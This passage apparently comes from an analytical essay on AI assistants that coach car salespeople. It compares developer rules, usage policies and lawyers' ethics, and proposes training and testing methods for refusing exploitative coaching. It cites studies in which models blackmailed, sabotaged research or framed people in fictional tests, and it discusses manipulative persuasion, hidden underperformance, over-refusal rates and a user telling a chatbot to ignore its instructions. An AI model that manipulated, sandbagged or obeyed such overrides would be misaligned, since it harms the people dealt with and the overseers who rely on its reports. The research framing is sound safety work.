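One of OpenAI's red lines is that it will not allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled" exclusion or manipulation. Advice that singles out a frightened buyer is targeted, and an assistant used in a thousand dealerships operates at scale. However, the commitment appears in a passage about human control over AI and participation in civic life, so OpenAI may not have had car sales in mind.

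The rule closest to the car sale concerns politics. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. The model should refuse to exploit those insecurities and offer to write a letter that isn't aimed at him personally. This rule protects someone who isn't in the conversation, but it covers only political views, so it wouldn't apply if the user wanted the neighbour to sell his car cheaply. In another example from the same document, a customer tells a car dealership's chatbot to ignore its instructions and sell a car for $1. The chatbot should decline, which protects the dealer.

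Other parts of the 2025 version favour helping the user. The model shouldn't act as "an enforcer of laws or morality", and it should refuse a request only when the rules require it. If a user has a legitimate goal but asks for help the rules forbid, the model should decline and suggest another way to reach the goal. For example, it won't explain how to copy a doctor's signature but will explain how to appeal an insurance decision. Similarly, a salesperson who asked it to invent a rival bidder could get help finding a true reason for the price.

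Two changes in the new version might affect the buyer, one for the worse and one for the better. The 2025 version had a fixed rule that models should limit the side effects of their actions, including disruption to "non-users". Users can now override that rule, although Mowshowitz reports an AI model's view that this makes no practical difference. OpenAI has also added that its models shouldn't get round a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly. The more natural reading is that this concerns an AI agent handing forbidden work to another program. If OpenAI also applied it to people, a model that may not deceive a buyer could not have a salesperson do it either.

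### Usage policies

A usage policy binds the AI developer's customers, so the assistant's vendor or the dealership can violate it even when the model does what they ask. These policies are often broader than the rules for models because they cover what customers do to anyone, including the other party in a negotiation.

OpenAI's October 2025 policy barred customers from using its services to manipulate or deceive people or to exploit their vulnerabilities. It also barred inferring people's emotions, but only in workplaces and education and with the same exceptions as the EU AI Act, so that rule would not have protected a car buyer. Anthropic's September 2025 policy went further in one respect by barring customers from tracking a person's emotional state without consent, which would seem to cover a secret alert in a showroom that a buyer is anxious. Google's December 2024 policy barred fraud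 and other deceptive practices, as well as monitoring people without their consent.

Developers revise these policies often, so a vendor would have to check the current text. OpenAI warns in its *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on November 20, that its rules are "no substitute for legal requirements, professional duties, or ethical obligations" and that people who break them may lose access. From the same date, businesses that give other people direct access to OpenAI's models need its approval. A live assistant with a model built into its own features wouldn't need this approval, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026).

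OpenAI would therefore have to find abuse after it happened, mostly through its own monitoring. A vendor that trains its own models, as Othello does, may not have to follow another developer's policy.

### What lawyers owe the other side

Lawyers have long had to reconcile loyalty to a client with honesty towards an opponent. Under Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association's model rules, which most US states have adopted in some form, a lawyer representing a client may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact or law to anyone else. The lawyer generally has no duty to volunteer facts that would help the other side.

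A lawyer selling the car for the dealer could therefore keep the $14,000 limit secret and could probably bluff about it, but inventing a bidder would break the rule. Claude's standard for its own statements is stricter because it also rules out the bluff.

Rule 4.1 is mainly about what lawyers say themselves. Rule 1.2(d) is a closer match for a live assistant, because it bars a lawyer from advising or helping a client to do something the lawyer knows is fraudulent. A lawyer who suggested the fake bidder to the salesperson would break that rule without speaking to the buyer. Rule 1.2(d) therefore covers a case that Claude's honesty rules leave out.

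Rule 4.1 can also require a lawyer to reveal a fact to the other side to avoid assisting a client's fraud, unless the duty of confidentiality forbids it. Often the lawyer can stop representing the client instead. An AI assistant should not bypass the salesperson and speak to the buyer, but it can similarly withdraw by telling the salesperson that it won't help with this.

The lawyers' rules offer less protection against exploiting fear. Rule 4.4 bars tactics that have no substantial purpose except to embarrass, delay or burden someone, and a dealer who frightens a buyer has another purpose, to get more money. Lawyers can also be more partisan because the other side often has a lawyer too, while the car buyer has nobody to help.

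### Three requests

The table shows how each set of rules would probably apply if the salesperson asked for help. Neither developer has published a ruling on these cases.

| Request | Claude's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec | Lawyers' rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I open high?" | Help | Help | Allowed |
| "Tell them another buyer is coming" (untrue) | Probably refuse | Probably refuse the lie and offer honest help | Forbidden |
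| "She sounds scared, how do I use that?" | Probably refuse to exploit the fear | Unclear | Mostly allowed |

Opening high is ordinary bargaining, and refusing to help with it would be a clear mistake. Askell and Carlsmith suggest imagining two reporters, one writing about harm from AI and the other about preachy AI. The second would have good reason to report on an assistant that lectured a salesperson for asking $19,500.

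The invented bidder should also be a fairly easy case. The request shows that the claim is false, and making the claim would usually be unlawful. Claude would probably refuse after weighing the harm, while an OpenAI model could refuse under its rules on illegal activity. The case is harder if the salesperson says only "mention the other buyer", because the model usually can't check whether that buyer exists, and both developers want their models to give people the benefit of the doubt.

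The frightened buyer is the hardest case, because the salesperson could respond to her fear well or badly. If she is afraid that the brakes are unsafe, showing her the service record gives her relevant facts. But the salesperson could also exploit a fear of being stranded without a car by telling her that this one may be gone tomorrow, making her more afraid to get a higher price. The constitution requires Claude's own appeals to emotion to be "accurate and relevant". Anthropic wrote that standard for what Claude says to people, but it would work just as well for what Claude advises others to say.

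The answer is less certain under OpenAI's rules. The model need not say anything false, the ban on exploiting a neighbour's insecurities applies only to politics, and a model that assumes good intentions might take "use that" to mean "respond to that". Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Model Spec is that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance in difficult cases. A worked example about a frightened customer would be more useful than another easy refusal.

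### Loyalty to the user or fairness to the buyer

One argument for loyalty is that people ask for help in a negotiation because they want somebody on their side. An assistant that quietly held back good advice to help the buyer would betray its user. Anthropic rules this out by requiring Claude to be open about any help it declines to give. A dealer who was refused help could also switch to a less restrictive model, and the developer would then lose a customer without protecting any buyers.

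A model also lacks the information to decide who deserves the better deal. It works from an imperfect transcript and may have no data on either side's finances. A strong duty to the counterpart would protect the employer when an employee wanted help negotiating a pay rise, or the landlord when a tenant wanted help negotiating the rent. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues against concentrating control over AI in a few hands. A model that decided how much each side should get from a deal would give its developer influence over millions of private bargains.

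The argument for a duty to the buyer is that the buyer has no other way to influence the assistant. A salesperson who dislikes its advice can complain, change the settings or cancel the subscription, so the vendor has a commercial reason to treat users well but not buyers, and may earn more by treating buyers badly. The buyer also never agreed to deal with an AI, and a developer's choice about one model can affect far more buyers than one salesperson could.

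Most people are also on both sides at different times. In the earlier calculation, the fake bidder gained the dealer $50 and cost the buyer $850. Someone equally likely to be either would lose $400 on average, and so would want a rule against the lie. The argument is weaker for car sales, because dealers are almost never buyers in their own showrooms, but it applies well to a general-purpose model that advises tenants, landlords, employees and employers.

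A duty not to wrong the buyer is much narrower than a duty to look after them, so these arguments conflict less than they seem to. An assistant can keep the dealer's limit secret, open at $19,500 and try to win most of the surplus while refusing to invent bidders or exploit someone's fear. Lawyers already accept the limit on inventing bidders while staying loyal to their clients. There is a good case for also holding a live assistant to the limit on exploiting fear, since the buyer usually has no adviser and doesn't know there is anything to guard against. The same limits should apply when the assisted party is the weaker one, such as a tenant asking for a lower rent.

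## Training and testing a model to refuse exploitative coaching

A developer's limits protect the buyer only if its model follows them during a sale. The developer needs to train the model to do this because honest and dishonest requests for help can use the same words. It also needs to test the model in different kinds of negotiation, because a model that behaves well in one may not behave well in another.

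### Whether models refuse to manipulate people

*LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 472 persuasion tasks with harmful goals, such as financial scams. Each model played the persuader, and GPT-4o usually played the target. Human checkers counted a refusal only if the model named the ethical problem, clearly declined and did not give in later. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most tasks, while Mistral-7B, a small open model, accepted most. Another small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, refused more often than GPT-4o.

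A high refusal rate didn't guarantee good behaviour. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted a task, it relied heavily on unethical tactics, which a developer who measured only refusals would have missed. The comparison with other models is imperfect because Liu and colleagues scored each model only on the tasks it had accepted.

They also ran 100 tasks with harmless goals, and told the persuader about the target's weaknesses in only some runs. On a scale from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present), Claude's use of manipulative emotional appeals rose from 1.29 to 1.77 when it was told the weaknesses, and its use of guilt rose from 0.70 to 1.28. An alert that a buyer is anxious gives a live assistant the same kind of information, so the alert alone might make its advice more exploitative. Pressure on the persuader, such as a deadline or a penalty for failing, had a smaller effect, raising GPT-4o's average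 score for unethical tactics from 0.24 to 0.29.

These models date from 2023 and 2024 and the targets were simulated, so the scores are weak evidence of how often a current model would behave this way. But the comparison with and without known weaknesses would be easy to repeat on a new model.

The grader in *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) judges whether a model's latest message was an attempt to persuade someone, successful or not. A test of live assistants could similarly grade suggestions that a salesperson ignored. *CogManip* (2026) tests models for manipulative behaviour over several turns of conversation. In both tests, the model itself does the manipulating. *Agentic Relationship Harm* (2026) is closer to coaching because it tests whether a model's output assists tactics such as isolation, secrecy and financial grooming, but it concerns personal relationships. None of the tests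 cited here measures how often models refuse to coach one side of a live negotiation.

Models can also refuse too much. *Blind Refusal* (2026) measured how often 18 models helped users get around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. It also included control cases, in which the user had no such justification. The table shows how often four of the models helped.

| Model | Illegitimate authority | Control cases | All cases |
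|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 70.3% | 33.5% | 54.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.8% | 3.8% | 33.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.9% | 2.9% | 28.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 17.2% | 0.0% | 8.1% |

Grok-4 helped most often when the rule came from an illegitimate authority, but it also helped in a third of the control cases. GPT-5.4 never helped in the control cases, but it refused about nine in ten people who had good reason to break a rule because it was unjust, absurd, or imposed by an illegitimate authority. Claude and Gemini were better at telling the cases apart. A live assistant needs the same ability, because one fact can make an honest suggestion exploitative.

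### Reasoning from written policies

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches a model the rule directly, whereas much earlier safety training left the model to infer it from examples of good and bad answers. Developers add the relevant policy to each prompt, and a model writes out its reasoning and an answer. A second model, which also has the policy, filters out poor examples. The developers then delete the policy from the prompts and train the model on the remaining reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the policy unaided. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers and a grader with access to the policy scores them.

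OpenAI reports that o1, which it trained this way, was better than GPT-4o both at resisting attempts to trick it and at answering harmless requests. That is encouraging because making a model stricter tends to make it refuse harmless requests more often. But o1 could reason at length before answering and GPT-4o couldn't, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

Live assistants often need small, fast models. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes training a weaker model on reasoning written by a stronger one. A vendor could use a slow model to produce the training examples and a fast one during the negotiation, although the fast model would still need time to reason before it answered.

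### Safe completions

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI changed its training for GPT-5. Its earlier model o3 had learned to judge whether a request sounded malicious. When asked for the current and wiring needed to ignite a firework material from a distance, o3 gave full details if the request sounded technical, but refused a request for the same information if the wording sounded more suspicious. A salesperson could exploit this weakness by asking for "urgency messaging" instead of a lie about another buyer.

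The newer method judges the answer instead. The model first learns to choose between answering fully, giving only general guidance, and declining with a reason and an alternative. Reinforcement learning then gives each answer a reward:

r = h × s

Here h is helpfulness and s is compliance with the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. An answer can be helpful either by doing what the user asked or by offering a good alternative. The table uses invented scores for a salesperson who wants to mention a rival bidder who doesn't exist.

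| Answer | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the lie | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| "Say there's been a lot of interest" (also untrue) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Declines the lie and suggests showing the brake invoice | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

The best answer gets the highest reward, but the vague lie scores higher than the bare refusal. If the model didn't think of the brake invoice during training, it would learn to tell vague lies. The grader therefore has to penalize vague lies almost as heavily as specific ones.

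Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in safety training. Outside reviewers rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the old version, which was trained to refuse. The reviewers found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%, with the rest tied. But on malicious requests about illegal activity, an automatic grader found slightly more unsafe answers from the new version, though these were probably less severe.

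The gains were larger between released models. GPT-5 gave safe answers 9 percentage points more often than o3 to ambiguous requests and 10 points more often to malicious ones, but the two models differed in many other ways.

The evaluation covered illegal activity, erotic content, hate and private information, so it provides little evidence about manipulation in a negotiation. Under its policy on wrongdoing, OpenAI also considers whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. Advice to invent a rival bidder might pass that test, because salespeople already know the trick. The test for live assistants should instead be whether a suggestion works by deceiving the buyer or using a weakness against them.

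### Teaching the reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied a more dramatic failure. In fictional tests, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a person for a crime to reach its goal. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well reduced the misconduct rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. Nearly tripling that training data lowered it to about 1%.

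Another dataset contained conversations in which a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm, and the AI gave careful advice about what to do. Training on three million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the test. The model trained on the advice also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour.

To make the dataset, Claude wrote and revised each user's dilemma, answered it, and then rewrote the answer using the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. The rewrite mattered most, and without it the rate of misconduct was 19%.

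A salesperson who asks about mentioning another buyer is in much the same position as the users in those conversations. But Kutasov and colleagues measured the AI's own behavior, not whether its advice became fairer to people outside the conversation. Their results are a good reason to try the method on negotiation advice but don't show that it would work.

### A procedure for live assistants

The following procedure is a proposal that combines these methods. None of the studies tested the combination.

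The developer would start by writing a policy, which could follow the format of *STAR-1* (2025), a set of 1,000 training examples for reasoning models. *STAR-1* states an objective and gives rules for how to respond in each of eight safety categories. A policy for negotiation advice also needs to consider the counterpart's situation.

| Tactic | Buyer with no apparent weakness | Buyer who is tired, frightened or short of money |
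|---|---|---|
| Open with a high price | Help | Help |
| Make a claim about the car | Help if the records support it | Same, starting with facts about what worries them |
| Mention a rival bidder or deadline | Help only if it is real | Same, but don't repeat it to add pressure |
| Ask for a decision | Help | Help, but don't time it to the weakness |
| Appeal to emotion | Help if the emotion fits the facts | Same, but don't increase the fear |

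The labels in *Agentic Relationship Harm* describe what a model's output helps with and don't diagnose the user. A sales policy could usefully do the same, so that the assistant would only have to decide whether a particular suggestion was acceptable, not whether the salesperson was dishonest. The paper also has labels for misuse of memory and for scheduled follow-ups. A sales policy should cover these too, since an assistant could remember that a buyer was going through a divorce and suggest a good evening to call.

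The next step is to generate pairs of conversations that are identical except for one morally relevant fact. In one pair, it is 5:40 on a Friday. The salesperson is asking $17,500, and the buyer has offered $16,000 and says, "I'd like to think about it." The salesperson types "mention the other buyer?" into a phone. The assistant can read the dealership's calendar and knows that winter tyres are in stock.

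| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that differs | Someone has booked a viewing of this car at ten tomorrow | Nobody else has enquired about this car |
| Preferred whisper | "Yes, tomorrow ten" | "No. Offer tyres" |
| Preferred text on screen | "You can say someone is viewing it at ten tomorrow. Don't say they've made an offer, because I can't see one." | "I won't suggest mentioning another buyer, because I can't find one. If there is one, tell me. You could offer $17,000 with the winter tyres." |

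The alternative in version B still serves the dealer. If the buyer accepts, the dealer gains $2,800 after paying for the tyres and the buyer gains $1,500. If the salesperson had accepted the buyer's offer, the dealer would have gained $2,000.

Since the salesperson's request is the same in both versions, the model can't get both answers right by reacting to the words "other buyer". A second kind of pair would change the buyer's situation. For example, the salesperson asks whether to request a signature, and in one version the buyer has just said they haven't slept for two nights. In that version, the preferred answer is to offer to hold the price until tomorrow. Other pairs should change something irrelevant, such as whether the buyer mentions a child while asking for the service history. The answer should then stay the same, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse whenever a buyer mentions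 a child.

A strong model would draft each preferred answer and then revise it using the relevant part of the policy, as in Kutasov and colleagues' method. Each answer should decline only the exploitative part, explain why, and offer a fair tactic. People who know car sales should check a sample to make sure the tactics are ones a salesperson would use.

The developer would then train the model on these examples with the policy removed from the prompt, and follow this with reinforcement learning, using a reward such as h × s. The grader should judge the model on the information available to it at the time. If the grader penalized the model for relying on a false calendar entry, the model would learn never to mention other buyers, even real ones.

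The last step is to test the model on negotiations unlike those in its training data. The main score should be the share of pairs in which it gets both answers right. In pairs like the one above, a model that always refuses gets half of the individual answers right but none of the pairs. A model that gets each answer right 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets both right in 81% of pairs.

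### Whether good behaviour carries over

Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey works at Anthropic, which published the encouraging results in *Teaching Claude Why* seven months earlier.

In that earlier work, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the blackmail test, but Anthropic had trained it on similar scenarios. In situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on those scenarios. A vendor that trained its assistant only on car sales could likewise get an excellent score on car sales and learn little about how the assistant would behave in a rent negotiation.

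The evidence on broader training is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well, which reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the benefits of such documents survived later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that documents about badly behaved AIs made a model behave worse in similar settings, but the effect tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason. In more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents showed good or bad AIs. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so these results don't show which approach would work for a live assistant.

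A developer should keep some kinds of negotiation out of training and use them only for testing. For example, it could train the model on negotiations over cars, rents and salaries, then test it on funeral arrangements, supplier contracts and debt settlements. It could also leave out one tactic, such as guilt, to find out whether the model recognises exploitation that wasn't in its training. In some tests, the assisted party should be the weaker one. The developer should publish a score for each setting, because a high average could hide failures in one of them. It should also repeat the tests after any further training.

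### Deciding in a few seconds

A live assistant has little time to reason about a policy during a conversation, but it can do much of that work before the buyer arrives. It could check the service history, the calendar and recent sale prices, list the claims the dealership can support, and choose from those claims during the conversation. A small, fast model could check each suggestion before the salesperson hears it. If the check takes too long, the assistant should stay silent, since a salesperson can usually manage without one suggestion.

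Kutasov and colleagues' results are promising here because their training data put the model's reasons in its answer to the user rather than in long hidden reasoning. They didn't test three-word answers, though, so the improvement might not hold for advice given through an earpiece.

The assistant also depends on the dealer's account of the facts. If the calendar isn't connected and the salesperson asks about mentioning another buyer, the best whisper may be "only if true". A dishonest salesperson can still lie after hearing that, but the assistant has not invented the buyer, and it should not make the lie more convincing by adding a name, a time or a price. The vendor can also look for patterns across conversations. If a salesperson has mentioned a buyer coming at four o'clock in 30 sales and the dealership has no record of any such visit, the vendor has good reason to investigate.

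Emotion alerts can lead to good or bad advice. After an "anxious" alert, the assistant could suggest pressing for a signature or asking "Is anything worrying you?" The question is safer partly because a wrong alert does little harm, since a calm buyer will say no. An anxious buyer may mention the brakes, and the salesperson can then show the invoice.

But the question could also lead to exploitation. If the buyer answers "I need a car by Friday", the assistant could suggest that the seller hold out for a higher price. The policy therefore has to cover both how the assistant gets the answer and how it uses it. Given what Liu and colleagues found about known weaknesses, the developer should run the same tests with the alerts on and off. If the alerts make the advice more exploitative, the simplest remedy is to remove them.

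### Why a refusal should be open

A developer might prefer an assistant that quietly gives weaker advice when a salesperson wants to exploit someone, because the salesperson wouldn't argue with it, look for a less restrictive product, or learn how to reword the request.

However, secretly weaker advice would harm honest users whenever the assistant made a mistake. Suppose another buyer really is coming at ten tomorrow, but the calendar is out of date. The salesperson can correct the assistant if it openly declines to mention that buyer, but may lose money without knowing why if it recommends accepting $16,000 and hides that it has weakened its advice. The vendor couldn't count such mistakes, because nobody would report them. A model that learned to mislead its users to prevent exploitation might also mislead them for bad reasons.

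Hidden underperformance may also become harder to detect from a model's written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Safe completions carry a smaller version of this risk, because a user who gets only general guidance on a restricted request may think the answer is complete. The grader should therefore require the model to mention what it has left out. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a method for steering a model while it runs, aims to keep refusals clear and add an explanation and constructive alternatives.

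The assistant can be open about its limits without announcing every tactic it decides not to suggest, which would be distracting and might give the salesperson ideas. The vendor can explain the limits once, before the first sale, for example that the assistant never suggests false claims or uses signs of tiredness to time an offer. When the salesperson directly asks for something the assistant won't do, it should tell them at once, perhaps with a brief "not that" through the earpiece and the reason on a screen.

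### The cost of wrong refusals

Suppose salespeople make 1,000 requests, of which 20 are exploitative. An assistant that detects 95% of exploitative requests and wrongly refuses 5% of the others would produce:

0.95 × 20 = 19 correct refusals

0.05 × 980 = 49 wrong refusals

Only 19 of the 68 refusals (28%) would be correct because, as with the "anxious" alerts, most cases are harmless. For correct refusals to outnumber wrong ones, the assistant would have to wrongly refuse fewer than 1.9% of harmless requests.

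A test with too many exploitative requests would hide this problem. The table uses the same error rates throughout.

| Exploitative requests per 1,000 | Correct refusals | Wrong refusals | Share of refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 200 | 190 | 40 | 83% |
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |

Matched pairs like the one in the car sale contain an equal number of acceptable and exploitative requests, so they are good for training but can't show how often an assistant would annoy its users. The developer needs a sample of ordinary requests from real sales to measure that.

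A long sales negotiation also gives the assistant many chances to wrongly refuse a harmless request. If it responds to 30 harmless requests, each with an independent 5% chance of a wrong refusal, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. At a rate of 0.5%, it would be about 14%. A salesperson who keeps getting refusals for no good reason will probably switch the assistant off.

The number of errors of each kind doesn't show which kind does more damage. In the earlier example, an invented bidder cost the buyer $850 on average. If each of the 19 correct refusals prevented one such lie, buyers would save $16,150, so the 49 wrong refusals would have to cost more than about $330 each to outweigh this. But many salespeople would tell the lie without help. If only a quarter of the correct refusals prevented a lie, the break-even cost per wrong refusal would fall to about $80.

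A mistaken refusal does less harm when the assistant suggests a better alternative. If it wrongly declines to mention a real buyer but suggests offering the tyres, the salesperson still has something useful to say. A developer can therefore reduce the harm from over-refusal by improving the alternatives, even if the model gets no better at recognising exploitation.

### Measuring what happens to the counterpart

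A test of exploitative coaching has to measure what happens to the person on the other side, as well as what the tool does for its user. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish between harm in the process, which occurs whenever an AI tries to manipulate someone, and harm in the outcome, such as a bad decision. They found that the number of manipulative tactics a model used did not consistently predict how much it influenced people. A developer should therefore count exploitative suggestions and measure their effects.

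The simplest outcome measure is the buyer's surplus, counting a failed deal as zero. But exploitation and hard bargaining both reduce that surplus, so it can't distinguish between them. An experiment could do so by adding a group of salespeople whose assistant gives only suggestions that human reviewers have approved. The figures below are invented.

| Salesperson's help | Average price | Buyer's gain | Buyers who believe in a nonexistent rival |
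|---|---|---|---|
| None | $16,000 | $2,000 | 5% |
| Approved suggestions only | $16,500 | $1,500 | 5% |
| Assistant before training | $17,100 | $900 | 40% |
| Assistant after training | $16,600 | $1,400 | 8% |

Before training, the assistant raises the price buyers pay by $1,100, $500 through honest bargaining and $600 through exploitation. Training removes $500 of that $600. The dealer still gets $600 more than without an assistant, so the product is still useful. If the price after training had fallen well below $16,500, the assistant might be refusing too much.

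The last column matters because a false belief can do harm that the buyer doesn't notice. After the negotiation, researchers could ask buyers what they believe about the car, its competitors and other interested buyers, and compare the answers with the facts. When a false belief changes the most a buyer would pay, its size in dollars is:

false gain = (believed limit − price) − (true limit − price) = believed limit − true limit

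In the earlier example, the false claim about repairs raised the buyer's limit from $18,000 to $19,000, which produced a false gain of $1,000 that a satisfaction survey would not have shown.

Researchers could then tell the buyers the truth, including what the assistant had suggested, and let them keep the deal or reopen it. Buyers who had faced honest bargaining might be annoyed but should have less reason to reopen the deal than those who had acted on a lie. The study would have to use role-play with small stakes because, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, researchers can't ethically cause people real harm. People should play the buyers, since a simulated buyer may not get tired or frightened the way a person does.

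Average losses can also hide serious harm to a few people. If an assistant costs buyers $50 on average, every buyer may have lost $50, or one in 20 may have lost $1,000 and the rest nothing. Researchers should therefore report results separately for buyers who were tired, frightened or short of money, and for those whose accents caused frequent speech-recognition errors.
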